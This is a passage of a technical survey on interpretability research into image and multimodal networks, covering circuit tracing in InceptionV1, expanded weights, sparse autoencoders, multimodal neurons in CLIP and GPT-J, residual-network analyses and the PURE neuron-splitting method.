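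Other results in the same paper are more encouraging for tracing. Boundaries were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class, and the difference grew in later layers. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model, directions extracted from one layer's activations were largely monosemantic, although a strong version of the polytope view implies that their meanings might have changed with their magnitude. This suggests that some features keep their meaning over many regions, and that a trace made on one input can apply to similar ones. Regions are harder to define in most language models, however, because their smooth activation functions blur the boundaries.

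## Dog-head, car and curve neurons in InceptionV1

Every input and unit in the invented network had a label. In a trained network, an analyst has to work out what the units respond to before the weights mean much. A team at OpenAI did this for much of InceptionV1, the image classifier with the cat-and-car neuron, and published the results in the online journal *Distill* from 2020. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) introduced the team's approach of studying "circuits", which are sets of features together with the weights that connect them. Earlier researchers had displayed first-layer weights, which are easy to read because they act directly on pixel colours, and had reasoned through toy networks by hand. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) say they believe the project was the first to read meaningful algorithms from the weights between hidden layers.

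To trace a neuron, the team first worked out what it responds to. They used feature visualisation, which starts from random noise and adjusts the image until the neuron fires as strongly as possible, and checked the result against real images that make the neuron fire. They then found the units with the largest weights into the neuron, identified those in the same way, and repeated the process one layer further back. This is the weight test, and it has the weaknesses described earlier. Voss and colleagues admit that each neuron also has a long tail of small weights, and that they don't know how much those weights matter.

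The work was slow. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 neurons quite well and had covered about 80% of the early layers.

### Dog heads facing left or right

InceptionV1 learned from ImageNet, a photograph collection that includes about a hundred breeds of dog, and many of its neurons respond to parts of dogs. Olah and colleagues traced one group of these neurons across four layers. Over three layers, the network keeps mirrored pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, and each pathway inhibits the other at every step. Both pathways excite the neurons at the end, which therefore respond to a dog's head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases", where the cases are the two directions, and they call the final neuron "multifaceted". It is multimodal only in the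 sense that it has several substantial upstream inputs. It is not cross-modal, since InceptionV1 takes only images, and it is still monosemantic, because both inputs are views of the same thing.

The inhibition makes this more than a simple either-or. In a simplified version, let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, and let k be the strength of the inhibition:

L = ReLU(l − k·r)

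R = ReLU(r − k·l)

D = L + R

| Heads in the picture | D with k = 0 | D with k = 0.5 | D with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-facing only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right-facing only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 |

With no inhibition, D fires most strongly when both heads are present. With full inhibition, it fires for either head alone but not for both, which is the logical operation XOR. Olah and colleagues say the real circuit has some XOR-like properties, so its inhibition is presumably between these extremes.

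Position matters too, because every connection in a convolutional network is a small grid of weights. A neuron that detects a head with a neck responds to the head only on the side where it should be. Where the two pathways join, the areas that excite the final neuron extend from the centre in different directions. This lets the snouts of left-facing and right-facing dogs converge on the same point.

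Olah and colleagues were surprised that training produced something so orderly. The network could have responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout without separating the two directions. It may also do some of this, since they note that parts of heads influence the final neurons more directly, bypassing both pathways.

An ablation supports the trace. Olah's 2020 slides report that removing the right-facing head-and-neck detector made the network misclassify animals facing right. We would expect this if the network had separate pathways for left- and right-facing animals, whereas a network that relied on a jumble of parts would have little use for a right-facing detector. However, Olah gives no error rates, and showing that the damage was specific to one direction would require a comparison with left-facing animals.

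### Windows above wheels

A neuron in mixed4c, a middle-to-late layer, responds to cars. It has positive weights for window detectors at the top of its kernel and for wheel detectors at the bottom. Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, also lists a car-body detector among the neuron's inputs.

Summing the weights in each kernel hides this arrangement. Suppose each kernel has only a top and a bottom position. The weights for windows are 1 at the top and 0 at the bottom, the weights for wheels are 0 at the top and 1 at the bottom, and the neuron's bias is −1. An upright car gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. An upside-down car gives 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, so the neuron stays off. Both kernels sum to 1, so an analyst who used only those sums would predict the same output for both pictures.

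For each position in the car neuron's kernel, Voss and colleagues generated a picture of what all the input weights at that position jointly respond to. The pictures form a grid that preserves the spatial layout, with windows above wheels. This display works less well when one position responds to several very different things, as happens in a polysemantic neuron.

The weights alone can't establish that the car neuron is a conjunction of parts. As the earlier two-feature example showed, two positive inputs can be alternatives or a conjunction depending on the bias, which a picture of the weights doesn't show. One could test this with photographs of cars with hidden wheels. The neuron may well be graded, with each part adding to its activation and a complete car producing the most.

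### Cars stored in dog detectors

Olah and colleagues found that the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs, rather than containing another car neuron. They call this superposition and argue that it is, in a sense, deliberate, because the network had already separated cars from dogs in mixed4c. Their explanation is that cars and dogs rarely appear together, so a later layer can still recover the dog feature, and the network saves a neuron.

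The finding is good evidence that the network can separate cars from dogs, but weaker evidence that it mixes them to save space. Training might instead leave the connections that mix them in place because they do little harm. That explanation is closer to Cammarata's current view that ordinary learning failures account for much of the early evidence for superposition.

Either way, the mixture makes tracing harder. Suppose three neurons in one layer have these activations:

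n₁ = snout + 0.5 × car

n₂ = ear + 0.5 × car

n₃ = snout + ear

A neuron in the next layer computes n₁ + n₂ − n₃, which equals the car feature exactly, even though all three inputs are dog detectors. An analyst who labelled each input by its main feature would conclude that the neuron combines snouts and ears with the absence of a dog's head. Multiplying the weights back through one more layer gives the correct totals of 0 for snouts, 0 for ears and 1 for cars.

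### Expanded weights

Voss and colleagues call the result of this kind of multiplication "expanded weights". They use it most often to skip over bottleneck layers. InceptionV1 splits many of its layers into branches with kernels of different sizes. In a 5×5 branch, the network first uses 1×1 kernels to squeeze the upstream channels into a much smaller number of bottleneck channels, which makes the 5×5 step cheaper. The bottleneck channels are often polysemantic because so much information passes through so few of them. The expanded weight from upstream channel i to neuron o, at position (x, y) in the kernel, is

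E(i, o, x, y) = sum over bottleneck channels k of A(i, k) × B(k, o, x, y)

where A holds the 1×1 weights and B the 5×5 weights. The result is a 5×5 grid for each pair of neurons, as if the bottleneck were not there. To compute it, Voss and colleagues take gradients through the network after ignoring each nonlinear operation or replacing it with the closest linear one. For ReLU layers this is the path sum from the hand-traced network, with every intermediate unit treated as on.

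The method can reveal a pattern that is not clear from individual connections. For example, neuron 208 in the layer mixed3b takes its strongest inputs from five neurons that distinguish black and white from colour. The expanded weights to the layer before show that these inputs together make the neuron respond when there is no colour in the centre of its field of view.

Ignoring the nonlinearities also loses information. In the simplified dog-head circuit, the path from l to D through L has strength 1 and the path through R has strength −k, so the expanded weight from l to D is 1 − k. But when the picture contains only a left-facing head, R is off and the true slope of D with respect to l is 1. With full inhibition (k = 1), the expanded weight is 0, even though removing the left-facing head from that picture would turn D off.

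Voss and colleagues found a real case of this in neurons that detect the boundaries of objects. One cue for a boundary is a change from fine to coarse texture, which often occurs where a sharp object meets a blurred background. The boundary neurons respond to this change in either direction by combining two sets of detectors, one for each direction. Fine texture at a given place excites one set and inhibits the other. A fine-texture neuron two layers before the boundary neuron can therefore strongly influence the detectors in between, but its expanded weights to the boundary neuron nearly cancel. An analyst who relied on those weights would wrongly conclude that the boundary neuron does not respond to fine texture.

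Expanded weights describe the linear region where every intermediate unit is on, but some networks have no such region. In the dog-head circuit with k = 1, L is on only if l is greater than r, and R is on only if r is greater than l. No picture can switch both on, so the expanded weights describe a state that the network never enters.

Voss and colleagues suggest several ways around this but don't develop them in the article. An analyst can take the gradient for a particular image, find the largest gradient that any input can produce between two neurons, or collect gradients over many images and sort them into the main cases. Researchers later used expanded weights on CLIP, where the same cancellations can occur.

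### From curve detectors to edge filters

The team traced ten neurons in mixed3b, the network's fifth layer, in the most detail. Each responds to curves at a particular orientation with a radius of around 60 pixels, and still does so across a wide range of radii.

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) checked what the ten curve neurons respond to before tracing them. Drawings of curves could raise a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, according to whether they contained a curve that matched neuron 379, one of the ten. The images that strongly activated this neuron reliably contained curves.

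The neuron's weak activations are less clear but far more common, so the team weighted each level of activation by how much it adds to the neuron's average output. By this measure, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the output. The team thinks much of the rest comes from labelling errors, because visualising the contributions to the neuron often revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. This argument is a little circular, because the visualisation shows what the contributing units in the previous layer respond to. Many of those units are curve detectors themselves, so it may show a curve even when noise in the image activated them.

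These contributions reach back only one layer. To get to the first layer, the team traced the connections back through four steps:

| Layer | Units on the path to the curve detectors | Their main inputs |
|---|---|---|
| mixed3b | Ten curve detectors | Early curves and lines |
| mixed3a | Early curve detectors | Lines and very small curves |
| conv2d2 | Lines, very small curves, "combed" edges | Edge detectors placed end to end |
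| conv2d1 | Edge detectors that ignore which side is dark | Pairs of opposite edge filters |
| conv2d0 | Gabor filters | Pixels |

When a curve detector in mixed3a has the same orientation as one in mixed3b, the positive expanded weights between them form the shape of the curve. The later neuron therefore fires when there are small, correctly oriented pieces of curve at each point along the larger one. Early curve detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same line. The pattern rotates with the later neuron's orientation.

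Detectors in mixed3a respond weakly to curves that face the opposite way. The team calls these responses "echoes", and the negative weights help to explain why detectors in mixed3b don't have them. Suppose that each early detector outputs 1 for its preferred curve and 0.3 for the opposite one, and that a later neuron adds the output of the matching detector and subtracts half the output of the opposite detector. The later neuron computes 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 for its preferred curve. For the opposite curve it computes 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, which the ReLU turns into 0, removing the echo.

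One layer further back, in conv2d2, the team found two kinds of unit that detect very small curves. Some respond most strongly to several curves nested inside one another, which may be why the later detectors respond to such a wide range of radii. Others respond to an edge with short lines sticking out of it, like the teeth of a comb. The later curve detectors also favour this pattern. The team suggests several possible reasons, including the spokes of wheels and the marks around clock faces, but doesn't clearly favour any of them.

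The lines and small curves are built from edge detectors in conv2d1, which are built from Gabor filters in conv2d0. A Gabor filter is a small striped patch of weights that responds to an edge at one angle, with the light and dark sides in fixed places. Many come in pairs that are negatives of each other. An edge detector in conv2d1 takes input from both filters in a pair, so it fires whichever side is dark. This is a union of alternatives, like the one for dog heads.

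It also limits what expanded weights can show. If g is the output of a filter before its ReLU, the pair gives ReLU(g) + ReLU(−g), or |g|. Multiplying the weights through to the pixels skips the ReLUs and gives g − g = 0, so the edge would vanish from the trace. The cancellation is rarely exact with real weights, but stopping at the Gabor filters and describing what each one responds to is still safer.

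This trace is about as complete as the method gets, but Olah and colleagues still didn't understand the role of many smaller weights. They saw no sign of a second cause that fires the curve detectors.

### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

People can easily see a sensible algorithm in a set of weights and be wrong, so the team tested its account by writing the algorithm from scratch. Olah wrote a short Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, from edge filters up to curve detectors. This was a "clean-room" reimplementation, a software term for a copy written from a description of the original instead of its code.

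*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the hand-set neurons with the trained ones on drawings of curves. Their responses were similar across a range of radii and orientations, but the hand-set neurons were less robust to changes in colour and texture.

This is stronger evidence than a weight diagram, because a wrong account of the algorithm would probably have produced neurons that didn't detect curves. It shows that the algorithm is sufficient to detect curves, but not that the trained neurons do nothing else. The resulting neurons lack robustness to colour and texture, which suggests that some of the weights the team left out have a purpose.

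Curve detectors are also unusually easy to analyse. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, but its neurons come in families of rotated copies, so an analyst who understands one member largely understands the rest. This cuts the work by a factor of about fifty. Even so, the team expected to spend a week on the curve neurons and spent months. A car neuron has no such family, and the circuits behind it are deeper.

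### The problem of polysemantic neurons

The method depends on giving each neuron a label, which is hard to do for polysemantic neurons. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that we can't consider separately. A chain of three such neurons has 125 combinations of meanings, and a chain of four has 625. Most of these combinations probably play no role in the network, but we can't tell from the weights which ones matter.

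The main example in "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" is a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. "Zoom In" states that the neuron doesn't respond to something the three have in common, since feature visualisation produced whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Cammarata's later V-shape interpretation would make this neuron less of an obstacle, but it doesn't explain why the layer after mixed4c stores cars in dog detectors.

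By 2023, Olah described superposition as the field's main challenge. He argued that unless researchers understand how a network packs its features together, they can't know what its weights do, and unexpected behaviour might always appear. *Zoom In* had already suggested a solution, which was to "unfold" a network so that each polysemantic neuron becomes several pure features.

### Curve features that no single neuron represents

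A sparse autoencoder is a tool for doing roughly this. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. For a list of activations x, it finds

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where each dᵢ is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across the neurons, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total feature strength. The penalty pushes most of the fᵢ to zero on any given input. This supplies the assumption that recovering features from superposition requires, namely that few are present at once.

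Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same five layers as the curve trace. Each autoencoder had more features than its layer had neurons, from twice as many in the first layer to eight times as many in mixed3a and mixed3b. Gorton sampled activations from ten positions in each ImageNet image, favouring positions with large activations because most positions, such as those in plain backgrounds, produce little activation. Each autoencoder trained on 5 billion activations. In mixed3a and mixed3b, Gorton used only one branch of the layer to save computation. For mixed3b this was the 5×5 branch, where earlier work had found most of the curve detectors.

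Gorton found that a popular copy of InceptionV1 in the software library PyTorch differed slightly from the original in one normalisation step, and that this changed the model's behaviour significantly. Gorton corrected this step before comparing the features with the neurons that the original team had studied.

The ten curve neurons in the 2020 work left gaps in the range of orientations they covered. Cammarata and colleagues suggested that "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two very different orientations, helped to fill these gaps. Gorton tested the learned features on the same kind of synthetic curves. Some closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations in the gaps.

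One of the double curve neurons, number 359 in mixed3b, split mainly into three features. Two each responded to a curve in a single orientation, and the third still responded to a double curve. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger sparsity penalty. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double curve feature fell and those of the two single curve features grew. This is consistent with Gorton's suspicion, but it also shows that the features found depend on the sparsity penalty the analyst chooses.

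Other neurons also split. A neuron in conv2d1 that the original team could not categorise turned out to contribute to brightness gradients in various orientations, colour contrast and edge-like patterns. A boundary neuron that responded more strongly to fur on one side separated into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. Gorton looked at images from ten bands of activation between zero and each feature's maximum, to avoid judging features only by the images that activated them most.

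These results answer part of the objection. At least some neurons that looked uninterpretable carry parts of interpretable features, and some features were missing from the original account because no single neuron represented them. But Gorton calls the study a very early report and presents examples without trying to show how common such cases are.

The autoencoder may also have produced the new curve detectors because orientation varies continuously. A curve that falls between two neurons' preferred angles will activate both a little, and an autoencoder with room for extra features could assign one to that pattern even if the network never uses it separately. Checking whether later neurons read from the new directions would test this. The earlier formula for effective weights could be used for the check, with the autoencoder's directions providing the values that were unknown. Gorton relied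 mainly on dataset examples, feature visualisation and synthetic curves, and did not trace circuits through the new features.

Another limitation is that the original autoencoders relied on the assumption that each feature stays within one branch of a layer. In follow-up experiments added to the paper, Gorton trained an autoencoder on all the branches of mixed3b together and found that no feature was confined to the 5×5 branch. The most concentrated one had about 80% of its positive weight there, and many others seemed to be spread over several branches. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, so the curve results hold up fairly well. For other kinds of feature, an analyst who examines one branch at a time will miss some upstream inputs. Researchers have since gone on to trace the connections between learned features, mostly in language models.

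## Image and text inputs to single units in CLIP

InceptionV1 learned from photographs sorted into categories. CLIP, an image-recognition system that OpenAI announced in January 2021, learned from images paired with captions from the internet. One half of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other half does the same for text. Training makes the two lists similar when the image and text belong together and dissimilar when they don't. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each category, and CLIP picks the caption whose list best matches the photograph's.

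CLIP's image encoder receives only pixels, so a neuron in it that responds to text is responding to a picture of a word. The encoder learned to recognize some written words because many online pictures contain signs, labels or slogans. If a neuron responds to both a written word and a face, both traces end at the same first-layer filters, so any separate pathways for pictures and writing must lie between those filters and the neuron.

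### Neurons that respond to pictures and words

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes a neuron near the end of CLIP's image half that responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". A neuron in InceptionV1 that detects people responds to photographs of faces, but not significantly to drawings or text. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, a 2026 paper on models that process sound, credits Goh and colleagues with coining the term "multimodal neuron". Goh and colleagues took the word from neuroscience, where Quiroga and others had described a human neuron that responds to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name.

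The team looked at the images that activated each neuron most, generated feature visualisations, and turned common English words into pictures to see which ones fired it. Ordinary feature visualisation works poorly on these neurons because it tends to show only one of the things a neuron responds to, or a muddle of several. The team therefore developed a version that steers the picture towards a theme, such as faces or text. They first trained a simple classifier to recognise the theme from the activations gᵢ of an earlier layer. If f is the neuron's activation and wᵢ are the classifier's weights, the search looks for an image that maximises

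f + sum over i of (wᵢ × gᵢ × ∂f/∂gᵢ)

The product gᵢ × ∂f/∂gᵢ is gradient times input, applied to a hidden layer. With text as the theme, the second term is large when earlier units associated with text contribute strongly to the neuron's activation. Leaving out the gradient produced much worse pictures, which the team attributes to units that respond to the theme but have no effect on the neuron. The method traces inputs only crudely. It shows that text-like features upstream can activate the neuron but does not identify the units that carry them.

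The team also studied a few neurons over their whole range of activation, as Cammarata had done for a curve detector. For a neuron that responds to Donald Trump, they labelled about 650 images by hand without seeing the activations. More than 90% of the images that raised the neuron's activation above 30 standard deviations were related to him. The neuron also fired, though more weakly, for people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence.

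In a sample of 50 neurons, Goh and colleagues judged 76% to be interpretable, 18% polysemantic and 6% uninterpretable. Some of the polysemantic neurons they found respond to things with similar names. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. They suggest that such a neuron might be left over from early in training, when the network could not yet distinguish the words. This resembles Cammarata's later idea of recursive generalization, in which a neuron that responds to one pattern comes to respond to related ones.

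The share of neurons found to be polysemantic depends on the method used to look for them. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) followed each neuron's effect forwards through later attention heads to the output and described it in words. Each neuron matched several concepts, often unrelated ones such as ships and cars, but had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images.

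Written words can also change CLIP's answers. One neuron fires for piggy banks and for the string "$$$", and OpenAI found that adding this string to a photograph of a dog could make CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. In a test on 1,000 photographs, adding "$$$" produced the answer "piggy bank" 36.4% of the time, and adding the word "trash" produced "waste container" 95.4% of the time. These results are good evidence that written text affects the output, but weaker evidence about any single neuron, because the added words change many activations at once. Ablating the piggy-bank neuron while "$$$" is in the photograph would test that neuron's role more directly.

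### Splitting a unit at its last addition

These experiments do not show how pictures and words reach a neuron. A group of students mentored by Voss investigated this in CLIP-RN50, a smaller model whose weights were public. Its image half is a residual network, which consists of blocks that each add their result to their own input. A shortcut carries the input past the block's convolutions to the point of addition. For each of the 2,048 channels in the final layer, the output is

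f = ReLU(s + c)

where s is the value of the same channel at the end of the previous block and c is the output of the last block's final convolution. Each final unit therefore has only two direct inputs, and an analyst can record both for any image.

The students looked for what they called "enrichment circuits", in which the shortcut and the convolution supply different facets of a concept, or different media. For example, they conjectured that a Trump neuron might add a detector for his name to a detector for his face.

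To find candidates, they made pictures of single words and looked for the unit that each word activated most. At first they found only a general text detector. They then subtracted the activations for the meaningless string "eeeeee", which left the units that responded to a particular word. They also compared s and c on the final unit's feature visualisation and calculated the shortcut's share, s / (s + c). The last column of the table gives the effective number of inputs, calculated from these shares with the earlier formula.

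| Final unit | Shortcut responds to | Convolution responds to | Shortcut's share | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | The word "you" | Bloody wounds | 99.66% | 1.01 |
| 295 | Daisies | Monarch butterflies | 98% | 1.04 |
| 11 | American football | Babies | 15% | 1.34 |

Both inputs are added with a weight of 1, so calculating N from weights instead would give exactly 2 for every unit in the layer. A diagram of the "you" unit would show two equal connections carrying unrelated features, and the students called it a clear enrichment circuit. But on the image they used, the wound detector supplied about 0.3% of the input, and the photographs that activated the final unit most all showed the word "you". Similarly, butterflies do not appear among the daisy unit's top images.

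The equal weights are misleading because the network can control the size of c inside the block, before the addition. *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (Longon, 2024) found that, in a smaller residual network, channels that mostly passed their shortcut input through had smaller weights in the layers just before the addition.

The football and baby unit is the best example of a unit with two substantial inputs. It fires most strongly for babies but also for football, so it is polysemantic as well as multimodal. Both of its inputs respond to pictures of objects, so it isn't cross-modal. The "you" unit combines writing with pictures of unrelated things, so it isn't cross-modal in the way the Spider-Man neuron is. None of the students' examples has the structure they conjectured for the Trump neuron, in which one input responds to the name and the other to the face.

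### The cap unit

The students traced final unit 2 further. It responds to pictures of hats and to several words, including "cap", "famous", "savage" and some obscenities. Its shortcut responds to ordinary pictures of hats, while its convolution responds to trucks and swear words, and less strongly to hats. The students concluded that the unit is mainly a hat detector whose response to obscene words comes from the convolution.

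The shortcut value is itself the result of an addition in the previous block, so they split it again. They then used expanded weights to find the strongest connections into the convolution on each side:

| Convolution | Responds to | Strongest positive inputs | Strongest negative inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous block | Hats, especially woollen ones | Domes; clothes racks or shop aisles | Sombreros; boots |
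| Last block | Trucks, swear words, some hats | Skateboarders; cruise ships | A unit with no clear meaning; computer chips |

The first row makes some sense, since a dome is round like a woollen hat and the negative connection from sombreros could help to separate one type of hat from another. In the second row, the skateboarder and cruise-ship inputs might explain why the convolution responds to skateboarders and heavy machinery, but neither explains the swear words. The students therefore found the convolution that supplies the swear-word input, but not how the network recognises the words. The "computer chip" unit also responds to wind turbines, oil and shipping containers, so after tracing back only two blocks, the students already faced the problem of labelling polysemantic neurons.

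The weaknesses of expanded weights described earlier apply here too. The students found that the strengths of the connections into a unit followed a roughly exponential distribution, with a few strong inputs and many weak ones, so naming only the two strongest on each side leaves most of the connections unexamined.

### How many units have two substantial inputs

The students repeated the measurement across the final layer, using feature visualisations from OpenAI Microscope, a public catalogue of neurons. In about 86% of channels, the shortcut supplied more than 90% of the input. In the remaining channels, roughly 290 of 2,048, the last convolution supplied at least 10%. The second-to-last block gave similar results. Where the shortcut dominated, the images that most activated the channel barely changed from one block to the next, while the convolution between them often responded to something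 unrelated. The students concluded that enrichment circuits are the exception, and that the network's features are mostly formed before the last two blocks.

This conclusion depends on a single picture for each unit, and that picture favours the stronger input. Suppose the "you" unit had these values (the numbers are invented):

| Picture | s | c | Output | Shortcut's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
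| The word "you" | 10 | 0.03 | 10.03 | 99.7% |
| A wound | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0% |

Feature visualisation searches for the input that gives the highest output, so it would produce the word and give a share of 99.7%. But the unit would still respond to wounds, and that response would come entirely from the convolution. The photographs that activate the unit most cannot show whether it responds to wounds, because they also come from the top of its output range. The real "you" unit may ignore wounds, but one would have to show it photographs of wounds to find out.

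The share also doesn't show when the convolution inhibits the unit. The shortcut value s has already passed through a ReLU, so it cannot be negative, but the convolution's value c can be. If s is 10 and c is −2, the share is 10/8, or 125%, which counts as "over 90%" even though the convolution removes a fifth of the shortcut's signal. Such cases may be uncommon on images designed to maximise the sum, but they could matter more on photographs.

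The students doubted that feature visualisations measured contributions reliably, and wanted to repeat the experiment with each unit's top 100 photographs and average the results. Later work supports their doubt. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) modified a network so that all 512 units in one layer had nearly identical feature visualisations, without changing its accuracy on photographs. They also found that unmodified networks process feature visualisations largely along different paths from natural images. This is a particular problem for the students' measurement, which compares two paths. Feature visualisations usually produce much larger activations than photographs do, and s and c may not grow by the same factor.

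Longon's measure for ResNet18 avoids part of the problem by using two pictures for each channel, one that best activates the shortcut and one that best activates the block's own output before the addition. The "mix ratio" is the channel's final output on the first picture divided by its final output on the second. A high ratio means the channel mostly passes on its shortcut, a low ratio means the block overwrites the shortcut, and a ratio near 1 means either input can activate the channel. The invented "you" unit would have a ratio of 10.03/3, or about 3.3, which shows that the shortcut is stronger without making the other input look negligible.

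In the last block of ResNet18, every channel had a ratio below 0.25, so the block overwrote its input. This is the opposite of the students' result for CLIP-RN50. It isn't clear why, because the two networks differ in size and training and were measured differently. But the comparison is a reason not to assume that residual networks generally finish computing their features before the last block.

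*Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (Longon, 2025) identified 46 channels in one of the network's middle blocks, about 18% of the block's total, that appear to use both inputs. They seem to receive a small version of a feature through the shortcut and a larger version through the convolution, which would make them multimodal but monosemantic, like the dog-head neurons that accept either direction. Replacing these channels with their average values consistently harmed the recognition of enlarged images slightly more than replacing randomly chosen channels did. Longon selected the channels with feature visualisations, though, so part of the earlier objection applies here too.

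### How far back the traces reach

CLIP-RN50 has sixteen blocks, and the cap trace goes back through the last two. The clean split into shortcut and convolution could have taken it only slightly further. The last three blocks form a stage in which a channel keeps its position from one block to the next. If no ReLU cuts off the running total, a final unit's output is

f = p + c₁ + c₂ + c₃

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the outputs of the three blocks' convolutions and p is the value that enters the stage through the first shortcut. The number of channels doubles at the start of the stage, so that shortcut needs a convolution of its own, which mixes all the channels from the stage before. Beyond that point a channel no longer has a single predecessor, and the analyst has to go back to weights, contributions or gradients. The traces therefore stop far from the edge filters at the first layer.

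They also stop before the point where writing and pictures come together, if there is a single such point. Some evidence about its location comes from CLIP models that use a transformer for the image half. *Dyslexify* (2025) trained simple classifiers on every layer to identify either the object in a picture or the word written on it. In models of every size, the written word became identifiable abruptly in the second half of the layers, and attention heads added this information. Earlier layers may still detect strokes and letters that such a classifier can't yet combine into a word. CLIP-RN50 also has a different design, so the result suggests where to look in it but doesn't identify a specific layer.

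### Image inputs to neurons in language models

Later researchers looked for cross-modal neurons in models that receive real text as well as images. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. A single linear layer, trained on captioned pictures, converted the output of an image model trained without text into inputs for GPT-J. The combined system could write reasonable captions even though GPT-J's weights stayed fixed.

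One possible explanation is that the linear layer turns images into something close to words. Schwettmann and colleagues tested this by finding the words nearest to the converted inputs, and these described the images no better than the words nearest to random inputs. The translation therefore seems to happen inside GPT-J. To find the neurons involved, they calculated a score for each one:

score = Z × ∂y/∂Z

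Here Z is the neuron's value at one patch of the image and y is the model's score for the first noun in the caption. This is gradient times input again, but it traces forwards from the neuron to the output. A neuron's output weights then show which words it promotes. One neuron in layer 14, for example, promotes "horses", "racing" and "ponies". Most of the high-scoring neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of the model's 28.

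Individual neurons were often only loosely related. For one photograph, the five highest-scoring neurons promoted words for young animals, birds, aircraft, boats and insects. When Schwettmann and colleagues ablated the 6,400 highest-scoring neurons, about 1.4% of the total, the probability of the chosen noun fell by 80% on average. Removing the same number of random neurons from the same layers had little effect. This is strong evidence that the caption depends on these neurons as a group, but it doesn't show how much any one of them contributes.

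Schwettmann and colleagues say they did not investigate how these neurons assemble their concepts from upstream inputs. GPT-J's design suggests that a neuron may respond to both images and text without having a separate upstream detector for each. Each neuron reads the residual stream through one set of weights, whether the stream carries a word or a patch of a picture. GPT-J learned those weights before it received any images, so the linear layer presumably learned to produce signals that the existing neurons could use.

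Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, surveyed all 352,256 neurons in the feedforward layers of LLaVA 1.5, a language model adapted to answer questions about images. They ran 23,000 pictures with descriptions through the model and, for each neuron, kept the 50 examples that activated it most. They called an example cross-modal if it strongly activated the neuron on more than four image patches and more than two pieces of text. For about 5.5% of neurons, over 80% of the top examples were cross-modal. In a second model, InternVL 2.5, the figure was 3.5%.

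These neurons were most common in the later layers of both models, whereas Schwettmann and colleagues found theirs fairly early in GPT-J. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Schwettmann and colleagues selected neurons that use an image to promote a word rather than neurons that respond to both media. LLaVA was also trained on images, while GPT-J was not.

Xu and colleagues found that cross-modal neurons can be monosemantic or polysemantic. One neuron responds to aeroplanes and airports in pictures and text, and another responds to doughnuts and carrots. They don't estimate how common each kind is, and they concede that the distinction can depend on the label. Aeroplanes and airports, for example, could be labelled as two concepts or as one, aviation. Their automatic descriptions of cross-modal neurons also predicted activations poorly, with an average correlation of 0.235 between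 predicted and actual activations.

Their method also doesn't fully separate the image and text inputs. The model processes each description after the picture, and its attention layers can carry information from the picture to the description. A neuron that fires on the word "doughnuts" may therefore be responding partly to the picture of them. Presenting the word without the picture would show whether the neuron responds to the word alone.

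A neuron could also pass the thresholds without responding to the same concept in both media, for example by firing for doughnuts in pictures and carrots in writing. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) addresses this for sparse autoencoder features by generating one description from the image patches that activate a feature and another from the words that do, then measuring how similar the two descriptions are in meaning.

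## Splitting ResNet-50 neurons by their upstream inputs

The CLIP-RN50 measurements used one picture per neuron, so they can't show whether a neuron's inputs act together or on separate occasions. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) compared the inputs to a single neuron across the 100 images that activate it most. It mainly studied ResNet-50, a residual network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The tests covered the 2,048 neurons in the penultimate layer, just before the category scores, and were repeated on the smaller ResNet-34 and the larger ResNet-101.

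PURE, short for "Purifying Representations", rests on one assumption. If a neuron responds to two unrelated features, different upstream units should drive it in each case. The method has four steps:

1. Collect the 100 ImageNet test images that activate the neuron most.
2. For each image, calculate the relevance of every unit in the layer below. Dreyer and colleagues use gradient times input for this, applied to hidden units, because it matches basic LRP in ReLU networks.
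3. Treat each image's relevance scores as a vector, and sort the 100 vectors into two clusters with k-means. This algorithm assigns each vector to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats.
4. Treat each cluster as a separate "virtual" neuron. To classify a new image, calculate its relevance vector and find the nearest centre.

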